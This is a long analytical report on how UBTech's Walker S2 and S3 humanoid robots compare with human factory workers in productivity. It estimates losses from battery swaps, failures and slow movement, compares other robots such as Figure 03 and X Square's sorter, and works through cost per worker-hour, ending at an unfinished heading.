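Battery changes take up very little of the Walker S2's time. When the charge falls below 20 per cent, the robot walks to a station and swaps the pack with both arms. It has two packs and can run on one, so it can stay on during the swap. Culverhouse (2025), in *UBTECH Robotics’ Walker S2 humanoid robot offers autonomous battery swap capabilities*, reports that the swap takes roughly three minutes, in line with UBTech's own figure.

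Gadget Review reports that the Walker S2 needs a battery swap every two to three hours. The source is weak, but the interval is plausible, since UBTech's *Product Overview* gives a running time of more than 3.5 hours for the Walker Tienkung, another of its humanoids with two quick-swap battery packs.

A three-minute battery swap takes up 2.4 per cent of the robot's time if it follows every two hours of work, and 1.6 per cent if it follows every three. A robot that produces 50 per cent of a worker's output with swaps every two hours would produce 51.2 per cent without them. At the bottom of Tam's range, output would rise from 30 to 30.7 per cent. Swaps account for about one percentage point of the 50 to 70 point gap between the robot's output and a worker's.

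Even if the robot needs another three minutes to walk to the station and back, eliminating battery swaps would raise a robot at 50 per cent to only 52.5 per cent. If Tam's figure compares output only while the robot is working, batteries explain none of the gap. A worker who rests for ten minutes in every hour loses 17 per cent of the time, several times as much as the robot loses to battery swaps.

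### How much of the gap is slow movement?

Failures probably waste more time than batteries do. In September 2025, zhangxinyue (2025) of TMTPost reported Jiao's figure of a 93 per cent success rate for material handling and palletising (stacking goods on pallets), so about one attempt in 14 fails. If the robot notices at once and tries again, it loses about 7 per cent of its output. If each failure instead adds three minutes, as in the earlier example with a 60-second cycle, it loses 23 per cent.

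People nearby can also slow the robot. In the Korean trial, pauses for people nearby lengthened production by about 9 per cent, compared with 23 per cent under a conventional safety rule. The Walker S2 also works near people, for example when it retrieves empty trays alongside workers at SANY RE's wind-turbine factory. Stopping safely is harder for a two-legged robot than for the fixed robot in the Korean trial, because it has to stay balanced and can't simply cut the power to its motors. UBTech has not named safety limits as a cause of the Walker S2's low productivity, so applying the Korean figures to it is guesswork.

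We can combine these losses to estimate how fast the robot works when nothing interrupts it. Suppose that it loses 2.4 per cent of its time to batteries and 7 per cent of its output to failed attempts, and that people lengthen the work by 9 to 23 per cent. To produce 50 per cent of a worker's output, the robot would then have to work at 60 to 68 per cent of the worker's speed when undisturbed. To produce 30 per cent, it would need 36 to 41 per cent of the worker's speed.

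On these assumptions, slow walking, handling, perception and computation cause more than half of the shortfall, and interruptions cause the rest. This conclusion weakens if failures take longer to recover from. If each took three minutes, a robot with a final output of 50 per cent would already be working at 73 to 82 per cent of human speed when uninterrupted, and UBTech could gain more from faster recovery than from faster walking.

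## How UBTech intends to reach 80 per cent

A robot that is 50 per cent as productive as a worker takes twice as long per good unit, and a robot at 30 per cent takes 3.3 times as long. At 80 per cent, it would take 1.25 times as long. To meet its 2027 target, UBTech therefore has to cut the Walker's time per good unit by 37.5 per cent if the robot starts at the top of Michael Tam's 30–50 per cent range, or by 62.5 per cent if it starts at the bottom.

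Tam described two improvements in the January 2026 interview. UBTech wanted a single hand that could do several jobs. It also expected data from robots already in factories to improve later models, which would go to more factories and collect more data, "like a circle", as The Irish Times quotes him. He did not say how much either would add to the robot's productivity.

### One hand for several jobs

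UBTech's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* describes two recent robot hands. The fourth-generation hand has 11 degrees of freedom, and its fingertips can support 12.5 newtons, the weight of about 1.3 kilograms. Extra thumb joints let the hand flatten or pinch. The fifth-generation hand has 19 degrees of freedom, all motor-driven, and has touch and vision sensors. UBTech says it can adapt to more complex factory work.

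It is unclear whether either hand removes the need to swap hands between jobs. According to 快科技, the new Walker S3's hand can switch between different kinds of work. But UBTech also promotes the S3's quick-release arms and end effectors, which suggests that customers will still swap hands for some jobs, although quick release also makes repairs easier.

A better general-purpose hand would mainly widen the range of jobs the robot can do. Suppose a worker spends half a shift stacking boxes and half sorting small parts. A robot that stacks at 50 per cent of the worker's rate and can't sort does 25 per cent of the shift's work. If a new hand lets the robot sort at 40 per cent of the worker's rate, it does 45 per cent of the work, but its productivity at stacking is still 50 per cent.

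The hand also affects the data loop. A recording of a robot at work includes the positions of its finger joints, so engineers can't easily reuse it to train a robot whose hand has different joints. UBTech could pool far more of its data if it used the same hand design for every job.

### Learning from robots at work

A working robot can record its camera images, the position of each joint, the forces on its hands, the instruction it received and whether the attempt succeeded. Some of the most useful recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, because they pair each image with a movement the operator chose.

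The recordings then need cleaning and labelling, for example to mark which object the robot was handling and where one action ended and the next began. UBTech has large models do part of the labelling and checks several models' answers against each other. During training, a vision-language-action model receives the images and the instruction and predicts the next movements. The training software compares these predictions with the recorded movements and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Engineers compress the improved model to fit the robot's chip, install it, and collect the cases it still gets wrong for the next round.

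UBTech describes the cycle as "more data – better models – wider applications – even more data". As one practical result, UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports that its robots can now handle problems such as a badly tilted container by themselves. If a person previously had to straighten the container, this could save minutes each time.

The loop is less certain to make the robot move faster. A model that learns by imitation tends to copy the pace of its examples, and people usually work more slowly through a remote-controlled robot than with their own hands. Engineers can speed up the movements afterwards, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different movements and receives a score that can reward speed. UBTech uses reinforcement learning, but its stated aims for factory work are a higher success rate and greater stability.

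More recordings of the same task also bring diminishing returns. If a robot fails seven times per 100 attempts and each fourfold increase in data halves its failure rate, the first increase prevents 3.5 failures per 100 attempts. The second prevents 1.75 but takes four times as much new data.

More recordings of an old task may barely help a robot learn a new one, because the contact between hand and object is different. UBTech says the Walker S2 can also strip soft protective sleeves from bolts, and no number of recordings of rigid boxes would show a model how a sleeve stretches when pulled. Some skills do carry over, such as walking to the right place and avoiding obstacles.

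UBTech's own results vary by task. Its robots succeed in 75 per cent of laboratory attempts at loading and unloading, which includes picking up parts and placing them precisely. Almost a year earlier, Jiao Jichao gave a figure of 93 per cent for material handling and palletising.

UBTech added variety to its training data by generating roughly ten million simulated examples with darkness, overexposure, motion blur and randomly placed objects. It reports that a vision system trained on simulated and real data locates objects to the millimetre with 99.5 per cent accuracy under changing light and in different stacks. That accuracy should help a robot do a familiar job in a less familiar place, but it is weaker evidence that the robot can learn a new job quickly, since finding an object is only the first step in handling it.

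The amount of real data is hard to judge. UBTech says its robots had accumulated more than 100 million pieces of data on production lines by the end of 2025, but does not define a piece. If each piece is a single camera image and the camera takes 30 a second, 100 million would be about 926 hours of video, which one robot could record in 39 days of continuous work. If each is a complete one-minute task, the total would be 190 years of work, which is implausible for a fleet that UBTech mostly delivered late in the year.

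In August 2026 UBTech's Jiao called data one of the biggest obstacles to better robot models. He told Yicai that data remained expensive because people had to operate the robots remotely and label the recordings, and because simulation used costly computing power. He said robot data was also more complex than data for self-driving cars, because engineers had to align recordings from different sensors and add labels in three dimensions. UBTech is trying to automate more of the cleaning and labelling.

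Other Chinese manufacturers have similar trouble. PwC China's white paper *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) identifies difficulty closing the data loop as the main bottleneck for their models. Robots in data-collection centres can supply demonstrations in the meantime, but they are less likely to encounter the jams and misplaced parts of a real production line.

### What the Walker S3 changes

UBTech launched the Walker S3 on 29 November 2026, ten months after Tam's interview. It has nine cameras that give it a view in every direction, and software called Thinker-RSI that learns from data the robot collects on site. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Unveils New-Generation Walker S3, Edge Computing Power Reaches 2,070 TOPS* (2026) reports that this learning helps the robot handle unusual situations and greatly reduces the need for manual retuning. It adds that the robot's stability on real production lines is still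 unproven.

Most of UBTech's figures compare the S3 with its predecessor. Each improvement could reduce a particular delay, but a factory would need more data to calculate the effect on output.

| Claimed gain | Delay it could reduce | What a factory would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 2,070 TOPS of onboard computing | Pauses while the model computes the next movements | How long the pauses were before |
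| Recognition accuracy up 46% | Repeated looks and bad grasps | How many failures come from misjudging an object |
| Hand precision up 22% | Poor alignment in fine work | How many failures come from imprecise movement |
| Adaptation to new tasks more than 50% faster | Setting up a different job | How often the job changes |
| Repair time down 76% | Downtime after a breakdown | How often the robot breaks down |
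| Up to eight hours' running | Frequent battery swaps | How long the battery lasts under load |
| 30-second battery swap | Time at the battery station | Whether 30 seconds includes the walk there |

None of these figures is a productivity ratio, because none compares the robot's good output with a worker's. If an activity takes up a share $q$ of the robot's time per good unit, and UBTech shortens that activity by a fraction $r$, the time per good unit falls by

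$$q \times r$$

If repairs take 4 per cent of the robot's time, cutting repair time by 76 per cent saves only about 3 per cent of the total. UBTech needs to save at least 37.5 per cent, which the same cut would achieve only if the robot spent about half its time under repair.

Faster computing could save more time. TechNode reports UBTech's claim that the S3 has five to six times its predecessor's computing capacity, measured in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Suppose the Walker S2 paused for half a second after every 50 movements, as in the slow case in the previous section, which added 30 per cent to its working time. If its model ran five times as fast, the pause would shrink to a tenth of a second and add only 6 per cent, so the job would take 18 per cent less time. But if the S2 already paused for only 31 milliseconds, the saving would be less than 2 per cent. The model may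 also run less than five times as fast, because its speed depends partly on how quickly the chip can read its memory. UBTech could also use the extra capacity to run a larger model, which might make fewer mistakes but would lose some of the speed gain.

The recognition figure is ambiguous. UBTech may mean that errors fell by 46 per cent, or that the robot measures positions more precisely. Accuracy itself can't have risen by 46 per cent if it was already above 69 per cent, because it would pass 100. If recognition errors caused every failed attempt, cutting them by 46 per cent would reduce a failure rate of 7 per cent to 3.8 per cent. A robot at 50 per cent of a worker's output would then rise to about 52 per cent if it could retry at once, or to 56 per cent if each failure had taken three minutes on top of a one-minute cycle.

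快科技 attributes the 22 per cent gain in precision to the hand, while Gasgoo attributes it to stiffer wrist joints. In either case, the gain should help more with fitting a connector than with stacking boxes, where an error of a few millimetres rarely matters.

Faster adaptation could greatly help a factory that changes jobs often. UBTech says the S3 can take on new tasks without anyone writing code. Taken literally, a 50 per cent gain in efficiency would cut a 15-day set-up to ten days, but it would not raise the robot's hourly output once the job is running.

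The gain from faster repairs depends on how often the robot breaks down. If it runs for 100 hours between four-hour repairs, cutting repair time by 76 per cent raises its availability from 96 to 99 per cent. A very unreliable robot would gain more. If it broke down every 20 hours, its availability would rise from 83 to 95 per cent, which would raise its output from 50 to 57 per cent of a worker's.

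The battery claims have improved quickly. In August, UBTech's Jiao said the company's robots ran for about four hours. The interim results give a two-minute swap for a fourth-generation industrial humanoid, presumably the S3, since UBTech counts the S2 as its third generation. By November the swap took 30 seconds. But swaps reduce the S2's output by only about one percentage point, so faster swaps could add little.

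### Could these changes deliver 80 per cent?

The estimates in the previous section were based on the assumption that a Walker S2 at 50 per cent of human productivity lost 2.4 per cent of its time to batteries and 7 per cent of its output to failed attempts. If the S3 eliminated both losses, which is a generous assumption, its output would rise to 55 per cent of a worker's. If the faster chip also cut half-second pauses to a tenth of a second, the robot would reach about 68 per cent. It would still have to work 18 per cent faster to reach 80.

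If each failure used to take three minutes, eliminating failures saves much more time, and the same improvements bring the robot to about 82 per cent. The target is therefore possible from the top of Tam's range, but only if nearly every favourable assumption holds. From 30 per cent, these improvements would bring the robot to between 41 and 49 per cent, and it would then have to work 1.6 to 2 times as fast to reach 80 per cent.

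Most of that extra speed would have to come from walking and handling, and there is little evidence of it in UBTech's launch figures. The S3's top walking speed is 2 metres per second, the same as in the S2 brochure. Its new hips let it kneel on one knee in cramped places, and better motion control may let it turn and lift more quickly, but UBTech hasn't published how long it takes to move a box.

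The S3's lower weight could help because lighter limbs are easier to accelerate, but a 15-kilogram box pulls a lighter robot's centre of mass further forward. With the same assumed dimensions as in the earlier braking example, a 59.3-kilogram robot can brake only about 80 per cent as hard as a 70-kilogram one before it has to take a step. Unless the S3 compensates for this, it might have to carry heavy boxes more slowly than the S2.

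UBTech does not appear to have published a new percentage since January. The business reviews in its annual and interim results contain no ratio of robot to human output, and neither do the reports of the S3's launch. The closest thing to an update came in August, when Jiao told Yicai that over the same eight hours of work, a robot's total output could gradually catch up with a worker's, because robots do not tire and can continue as long as they have power.

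Breaks and fatigue can't close the gap by themselves. A robot at half a worker's speed would match the worker over eight hours only if the worker stopped for four of them. If the worker rests for ten minutes in every hour, the robot reaches 60 per cent of the worker's output. Jiao may have meant "gradually" to allow for faster robots, but he gave neither a number nor a date. In the same interview he said nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous, reliable and long-running robots on a large scale.

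The target is also loosely defined. UBTech has not said which task it will measure, whether the deadline is the beginning or the end of 2027, or over what period it will compare output. A robot working at 30 per cent of a human's hourly rate would reach 90 per cent if its output over 24 hours were compared with one worker's eight-hour shift.

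## How other robots compare with human workers

In May 2026 Figure AI, a Californian robot maker, livestreamed a ten-hour contest between its Figure 03 humanoid and an intern called Aime. Each had to find the barcode on a parcel and place the parcel on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Aime placed 12,924 parcels and the robot 12,732, according to ProPakistani. The robot reached 98.5 per cent of Aime's output, two to three times the ratio Michael Tam gave for UBTech's Walker S2 four months earlier.

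Much of that difference probably comes from the job rather than the robot. The same Figure model is slower than people when it sorts car parts into a trolley at a BMW plant.

### Figure's parcel contest

The intern averaged 2.79 seconds per parcel and the robot 2.83. Both averages cover the full ten hours, including the meal and rest breaks that California law gave the intern. If those breaks took an hour in total, which is a guess, he needed 2.51 seconds per parcel while working, and the robot worked at 89 per cent of his speed. The robot took the lead around the fifth hour, when he went to the toilet, and he later regained it. He finished with blisters on his fingers and said his left forearm felt broken, so he probably could not have kept up that rate every day.

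Figure probably used more than one robot in the contest. A Figure 03 works for four to five hours before another takes over while it charges, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. In a longer livestream that month, Figure used three robots, with one at the conveyor and two on chargers. If it did the same in the contest, the average output per robot was about 33 per cent of the intern's, although two robots might have been enough. The Walker S2 changes its own battery, so it doesn't need another robot to cover charging time.

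Figure planned the longer livestream as an eight-hour test but let it run for 200 hours. The three robots handled almost 250,000 parcels at an average of 1,248 an hour, according to 奇偶工作室's self-published column *深圳自变量机器人，把美国机器人一哥踢进斩杀线！145%效率，成本只有三成* (2026). That rate is only 2 per cent below the contest rate, which is good evidence of the robots' endurance.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. After the first 30,000 parcels, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures". Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, saw parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot had knocked off the conveyor. Adcock may have meant that the robots never stopped for long. He said a stuck robot resets itself, and a faulty one leaves for maintenance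 while another takes its place.

The contest scores don't separate wrongly placed parcels from correct ones, but a modest error rate would change little. If the robot misplaced 2 per cent of its parcels and the intern none, the robot's score would fall from 98.5 to 96.5 per cent of the intern's.

Howard's other objection, which matters more for a comparison with factory work, was that the robots were doing one small part of parcel sorting, while a real logistics centre also has to deal with exceptions. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, said the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same parcels. He regarded the livestream as a test of reliability and a poor guide to throughput in a busy centre. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* adds that the results come from Figure's own broadcast and not an independent test. Viewers could still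 count the robots' output themselves, which UBTech has not made possible for the Walker S2.

### The same robot at BMW

BMW is testing the Figure 03 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. "They're still slower than humans," Ulrich Wieland, the plant's vice-president for production control and logistics, told the New York Times, though he stressed that development was moving quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes the remark, and The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reprints the August article. Wieland gave no percentage, but BMW is a customer with real work for the robot.

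The job is called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them, according to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains why this is difficult. Parts may be partly hidden, or may have shifted or turned in transit. The robot has to grasp them with both hands while it steps and keeps its balance, fit each one into the correct slot, and then pull a heavy cart.

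The robot needed to do none of this at the parcel conveyor, where it could stay in one place and pick up small packages. The comparison is useful because both sites use the same robot model and control software, Helix 02, but it is imperfect. BMW was still validating the task and gathering experience in August, so the robot may get faster there, and Figure may have spent longer tuning its software for parcels.

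Figure's previous model, the Figure 02, worked in the plant's body shop in 2025. In each cycle it placed three sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture, to within 5 millimetres. The required cycle time was 84 seconds, of which loading could take up to 37. Figure also aimed for the robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, with no interventions during a shift. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives these targets but not how often the robot met them.

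It does give totals of more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours of running time. At three parts per cycle, that is about 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds. An 84-second cycle would allow almost 43 an hour, so the robot averaged about 56 per cent of the required pace. Although this is close to the top of UBTech's range, it isn't a productivity ratio, because the running time may include periods when the line was stopped or had no car ready, when a worker would also have had to wait.

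Figure's broader descriptions of its work at BMW need some caution. In February 2025 Adcock said that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot had only practised outside production hours until some time in March, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited task during production hours.

### Garment robots at 20 to 30 per cent

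Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, has a humanoid robot that loads fabric into automatic sewing machines. Its chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, put the robot's efficiency at 20 to 30 per cent of a worker's, according to *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang newspaper 钱江晚报. At a trade fair in Hangzhou in May, the paper's reporter watched a prototype take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. If Zhang's figure applies to that movement, a worker would need two or three seconds.

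The robot is slow even though it rarely fails. In July Aitu told Xinhua that its robots separated two pieces of fabric in 97 per cent of attempts, and that more than 98 per cent of the sewing that followed met quality standards. If a failed attempt only means trying again, a perfect success rate would raise the robot's output from 30 to about 31 per cent of a worker's. Slow movement must therefore account for almost all of the shortfall, unless failures take much longer to fix. The success rate applies to a single type of product and fabric, and the robot might do worse with another.

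Handling fabric probably limits the speed of Aitu's robot, which distorts the fabric if it grips too hard and drops it if it grips too lightly. Balancing on two legs can't be the cause, because the robot has wheels. Aitu also has to fit different hands for different processes, a limitation Tam also described for the Walker S2. The company still estimates that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

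In translation, Asia Business Daily attributed Zhang's estimate to the chief executive of "a Chinese factory", which makes it sound like a customer's assessment. Zhang runs the company developing the robot, so the low figure is an admission by the maker, like Tam's.

### Legless robots that beat people

The G2, an industrial robot without legs made by PIABOT Robotics, has worked faster than a person on one production line. Its job was to cut screw threads into holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. Xinhua reports that a worker took about 18 seconds per cycle and the robot as little as 12.9.

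At its best, the G2 produced 140 per cent of the worker's output while both were working. Xinhua describes the improvement as roughly one-third, which would fit an average cycle of 13.5 seconds. The report omits how long the comparison lasted and whether it allowed for breakdowns. The company says that in a separate trial at an electronics manufacturer, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. That supports the claim that the robot can keep working, but there is no worker's time to compare it with.

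X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, built a parcel sorter that has two robot arms with ordinary grippers, and no legs or torso. It takes parcels from the messy pile left after workers unload a truck, turns the labels towards the scanner and feeds the parcels onto a conveyor one at a time. According to X Square Robot (2026), the system handled 1,816 parcels an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy during a livestream on 12 August 2026, which implies at most about 36 errors an hour.

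The livestreamed run lasted an hour, but the company soon held a longer one at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. X Square Robot (2026) announced on 26 August that the system sorted 10,000 parcels there in 5 hours, 14 minutes and 1 second, or 1,911 an hour.

X Square Robot says on its website that the system can process more than 1,200 parcels an hour on working sorting lines, with fewer than 3 per cent going round again. The two demonstrations were 51 and 59 per cent faster than that minimum. Part of the difference may be because parcels reach the robot more slowly on working lines, but it is still a reason to be careful with any rate from a livestream, including Figure's.

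### Other robots

RobotEra, a Beijing company, has put its M7 humanoid to work at a China Post sorting site in Guangzhou. The robot turns parcels label-side up and drops them into the right slot. RobotEra says it handles up to 1,200 parcels an hour and has reached more than 85 per cent of a human worker's efficiency. eWeek's *China’s Humanoid Robots Can Sort 1,200 Parcels an Hour* also reports the hourly figure, but this is a maximum and so a poor guide to output over a whole shift.

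AgiBot's best-known result is harder to interpret. In July 2025 the Shanghai company livestreamed a team of its A2-W robots moving boxes between assembly stations for three hours. The team completed two "full logistics shifts" and moved more than 800 boxes in each, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Two ordinary shifts do not fit into three hours, so the hourly rate is unclear. If the robots moved all 1,600 boxes during the broadcast, the team averaged over 530 an hour, but if 800 is the total for an eight-hour shift, it averaged 100. To compare either rate with a worker's, we would also need to divide it by the number of robots.

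The evidence for the American manufacturers mostly shows where their robots work. Mercedes is testing Apptronik's humanoids for sorting and handling components. Agility Robotics has placed its Digit robot with Amazon, the parts maker Schaeffler and the logistics company GXO. When asked about Figure's livestream, Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He may be right about endurance, but a list of customers does not show how much work a robot does in an hour.

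Tesla has more basic problems with its Optimus humanoid. By September 2026 it was building several hundred a week, but the hands broke and the software could not apply what it had learned to new situations (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). A month later Elon Musk was aiming to deliver robots to customers in late 2027, and cited hands, durability and AI as problems (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A robot with a broken hand produces nothing until someone repairs it, so its speed when working is a poor guide to its total output.

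A staff member estimated unofficially that some robots, which may be UBTech's own, had about 20 per cent of a worker's speed or output on simple tasks, according to Notebookcheck's summary of a Reuters investigation. In April 2026 Reuters visited a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, which UBTech had won an $18 million tender to equip. More than 100 humanoids were there to learn jobs such as sorting crates and packaging noodles, and trainers guided some of them by headset and hand controller. A novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced one might get one in 50, according to Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026).

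That is below Tam's range but does not contradict him, because he was describing tasks the Walker S2 could already do, whereas these robots were still in training. The summary also omits the robots' model and whether a person was controlling them.

The table puts these results beside UBTech's. Most of the numbers come from the robot's maker.

| Robot and task | Length of test | Who gave the figure | Output or speed relative to a worker |
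|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, placing parcels | 10 hours | Figure | 98.5% |
| Figure 03, sequencing car parts | Trial still running in August 2026 | BMW | Slower, no number given |
| Aitu humanoid, loading fabric | Not given | Aitu | 20–30% |
| G2, tapping seat-belt parts | Not given | Xinhua | Up to 140% |
| RobotEra M7, sorting parcels | Not given | RobotEra | More than 85% |
| X Square two-arm sorter, feeding parcels | 1 hour | X Square for the robot, 奇偶工作室 for the worker | About 200% |
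| Humanoids in training, simple tasks | Not given | Staff member, to Reuters | About 20% |
| Walker S2, stacking and quality control | Not given | UBTech | 30–50% |

### How fast is a human parcel sorter?

The estimate of about 200 per cent for X Square's sorter is based on a worker who handles 900 parcels an hour. 奇偶工作室 gives that rate for a skilled person doing similar work, but cites no source for it. Figure's intern handled 1,292 parcels an hour, and X Square's system reached 141 per cent of his rate.

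Adcock used a different baseline of about three seconds per parcel for a person, according to TechRadar. Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* attributes the same figure to his company. That is 1,200 parcels an hour. The Figure 03 reached 106 per cent of that rate in the contest but still lost to its human opponent.

RobotEra's claims imply an even faster human worker. If the robot's 1,200 parcels an hour is 85 per cent of the human rate, a person handles about 1,410 an hour. The human rate could be lower, because 1,200 is the robot's maximum and the 85 per cent may refer to its average.

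| Robot's rate | Skilled sorter, 900 an hour | Adcock's estimate, 1,200 | Figure's intern, 1,292 | Implied by RobotEra, 1,410 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 in the contest, 1,273 an hour | 141% | 106% | 99% | 90% |
| Figure 03 over 200 hours, 1,248 | 139% | 104% | 97% | 89% |
| X Square livestream, 1,816 | 202% | 151% | 141% | 129% |
| X Square on working lines, 1,200 or more | 133% | 100% | 93% | 85% |

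Some of the variation is justified because the jobs differ. Picking from a heap takes longer than picking from a belt, and people work harder in a one-day contest than when they have another shift the next day. The best baseline for a buyer is the average output, over a normal week, of the people who already do the job. The intern's rate is too high for that purpose if he could not repeat it the next day, but Figure did measure it on the same task as the robot's.

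The choice of worker could matter just as much for the Walker S2. The fastest baseline in the table is 57 per cent faster than the slowest. If the workers at UBTech's customers varied as much, a robot with 50 per cent of the slowest worker's output would have only 32 per cent of the fastest worker's. Comparing one robot, doing one job at a constant speed, with different workers could then produce almost all of Tam's range.

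### What the faster jobs have in common

Most of the robots that approached or exceeded human speed worked at a fixed station. These included the Figure 03 at the conveyor, X Square's arms and the Korean soldering robot that worked at 89 per cent of human speed, none of which had to walk between picks.

However, a fixed station alone does not make a robot fast. The robot arm that Voigt and Haddadin tested also stayed in one place, and it was at best a third as fast as a person. Aitu's robot handles very light material and doesn't have to balance, yet it is among the slowest in the comparison.

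A robot's performance also depends on the objects it handles. Small parcels are light, and a robot can usually grip them in several ways. X Square's system coped with boxes and soft packages in a heap, so the parcels need not be identical, although 奇偶工作室 says that Figure used standardised ones. Cloth is harder because it changes shape as the robot moves it and has to lie straight before the sewing machine can sew it. The seat-belt parts are rigid and presumably almost identical, which may be why the G2 could work quickly on a job that needs precision.

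Mistakes also matter less in parcel sorting. If a scanner can't read a label, the parcel can go round again, which takes a few seconds. A car part in the wrong slot of BMW's trolley could reach the assembly line at the wrong moment and hold up a worker. A robot that has to be right nearly every time will often need to look again or move more slowly, which lowers its hourly output even if it makes no errors.

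The two tasks UBTech names have few of these advantages. Boxes are rigid, but the Walker S2 may have to carry up to 15 kilograms while walking and put the load down without losing its balance. Quality control involves no heavy load, but the robot may have to move around the part to see it, and a missed fault can reach a customer. Productivity of 30 to 50 per cent of a human worker's is therefore unsurprising for such work, and it is higher than the figure Aitu reports for fabric.

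Figure's and UBTech's robots did different jobs, so the contest doesn't show that Figure's is two or three times as good. Hurst warned in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person can do, and it is easy to make the same mistake about one that sorts parcels. A Walker S2 might do much better than 50 per cent at Figure's conveyor, while UBTech's boxes might bring a Figure 03 well below 98.5 per cent. A fair comparison would need both robots to do the same job beside the same workers.

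## When a slower robot is worth its cost

A factory can gain from a robot that works at half a person's speed, provided the robot is cheap enough and runs for enough hours. To compare the two, take a worker-hour of output to be the amount one worker produces in an hour. The robot's cost per worker-hour is then

$$\frac{C}{H \times p}$$

where $C$ is the yearly cost of the robot, $H$ is the number of hours it runs in a year and $p$ is its productivity ratio. Doubling the hours lowers the cost as much as doubling the ratio does, as long as the yearly cost stays the same. The ratio has to be an hourly one, or the long hours would count twice.

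### Working through breaks, nights and holidays

The Irish Times reported the analyst Kelvin Lau's view that 80 per cent of human productivity might be enough because robots need no breaks or holidays, and the arithmetic supports him. If a worker rests for ten minutes in every hour, a robot that works at 80 per cent of the worker's speed without resting produces 96 per cent of the worker's output over the same shift. If the worker also works 250 days a year and the robot works 270, the robot produces 104 per cent of the worker's annual output.

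The middle of Michael Tam's range for the Walker S2 is 40 per cent of human productivity. At that rate, working through the same breaks and holidays raises the robot's output to only 52 per cent of a person's, so it has to work nights as well. The table leaves out breaks and compares only hours of work.

| Productivity ratio | Hours needed to match an eight-hour shift | Output in 24 hours, as a share of that shift |
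|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.7 | 90% |
| 40% | 20 | 120% |
| 50% | 16 | 150% |
| 80% | 10 | 240% |

At 30 per cent, the bottom of Tam's range, the robot can't match one worker's eight-hour shift even if it never stops. At 40 per cent it needs 20 hours, which leaves four for maintenance and repairs. Battery swaps would take only about half an hour of that. Wear may be a larger problem. Xinhua reports that continuous operation places heavy demands on durability, heat management and component life.

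The factory also needs to have work for the robot at night. A robot that stacks boxes can work through a pile left by the day shift if the factory has room to store it. On a line that runs for one shift, the robot stops when the line does, and during the shift it may be too slow for the takt time. A factory that already runs three shifts has night work, but it employs three people at the station, one per shift. In 24 hours, a robot at 40 per cent of human productivity does 9.6 of the 24 worker-hours needed there, so the factory still has to cover the other 14.4.

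### An illustrative calculation

UBTech took in 590 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, or about 640,000 yuan each, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Suppose a factory pays that much for a robot, keeps it for five years and spends 10 per cent of the price on upkeep every year. The robot then costs 192,000 yuan a year, made up of 128,000 for the purchase and 64,000 for upkeep. If it runs for 6,000 hours a year, which is 20 hours a day for 300 days, each hour costs 32 yuan. Matching one hour of a human worker's output therefore costs 80 yuan if the robot is 40 per cent as productive as the worker, and 40 yuan if it is 80 per cent as productive.

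The newer Walker S3 reportedly costs 180,000 yuan. On the same assumptions, it would cost 54,000 yuan a year, or 9 yuan an hour. A worker-hour of output would cost 22.5 yuan at 40 per cent of human productivity and 11.25 yuan at 80 per cent.

The next table adds a factory that can use the robot for only one long shift, 2,400 hours a year. All figures are in yuan per worker-hour.

| Productivity ratio | 640,000-yuan robot, 6,000 hours | 640,000-yuan robot, 2,400 hours | 180,000-yuan robot, 6,000 hours | 180,000-yuan robot, 2,400 hours |
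|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 107 | 267 | 30 | 75 |
| 40% | 80 | 200 | 22.5 | 56 |
| 50% | 64 | 160 | 18 | 45 |
| 80% | 40 | 100 | 11.25 | 28 |

Whether these robots are worth their cost depends on the cost of labour, which varies between Chinese cities and industries. A worker who costs an employer 96,000 yuan a year, including social insurance, and works 2,400 hours costs 40 yuan an hour. This is an illustrative assumption, not an official average. Compared with this worker, the 640,000-yuan robot is more expensive at every productivity level in Tam's range and breaks even only at 80 per cent. The 180,000-yuan robot is cheaper than the worker throughout the range if it runs for 6,000 hours, but more expensive if it runs for 2,400.

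The same calculation gives the highest price worth paying. At 40 yuan an hour and 6,000 hours a year, a factory could pay up to 320,000 yuan for a robot at 40 per cent of human productivity and 640,000 for one at 80 per cent. Each additional ten percentage points of productivity adds 80,000 yuan to that price. UBTech can therefore make the Walker worth buying by making it faster or by cutting its price, which may be easier.

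### How much does a Walker cost?

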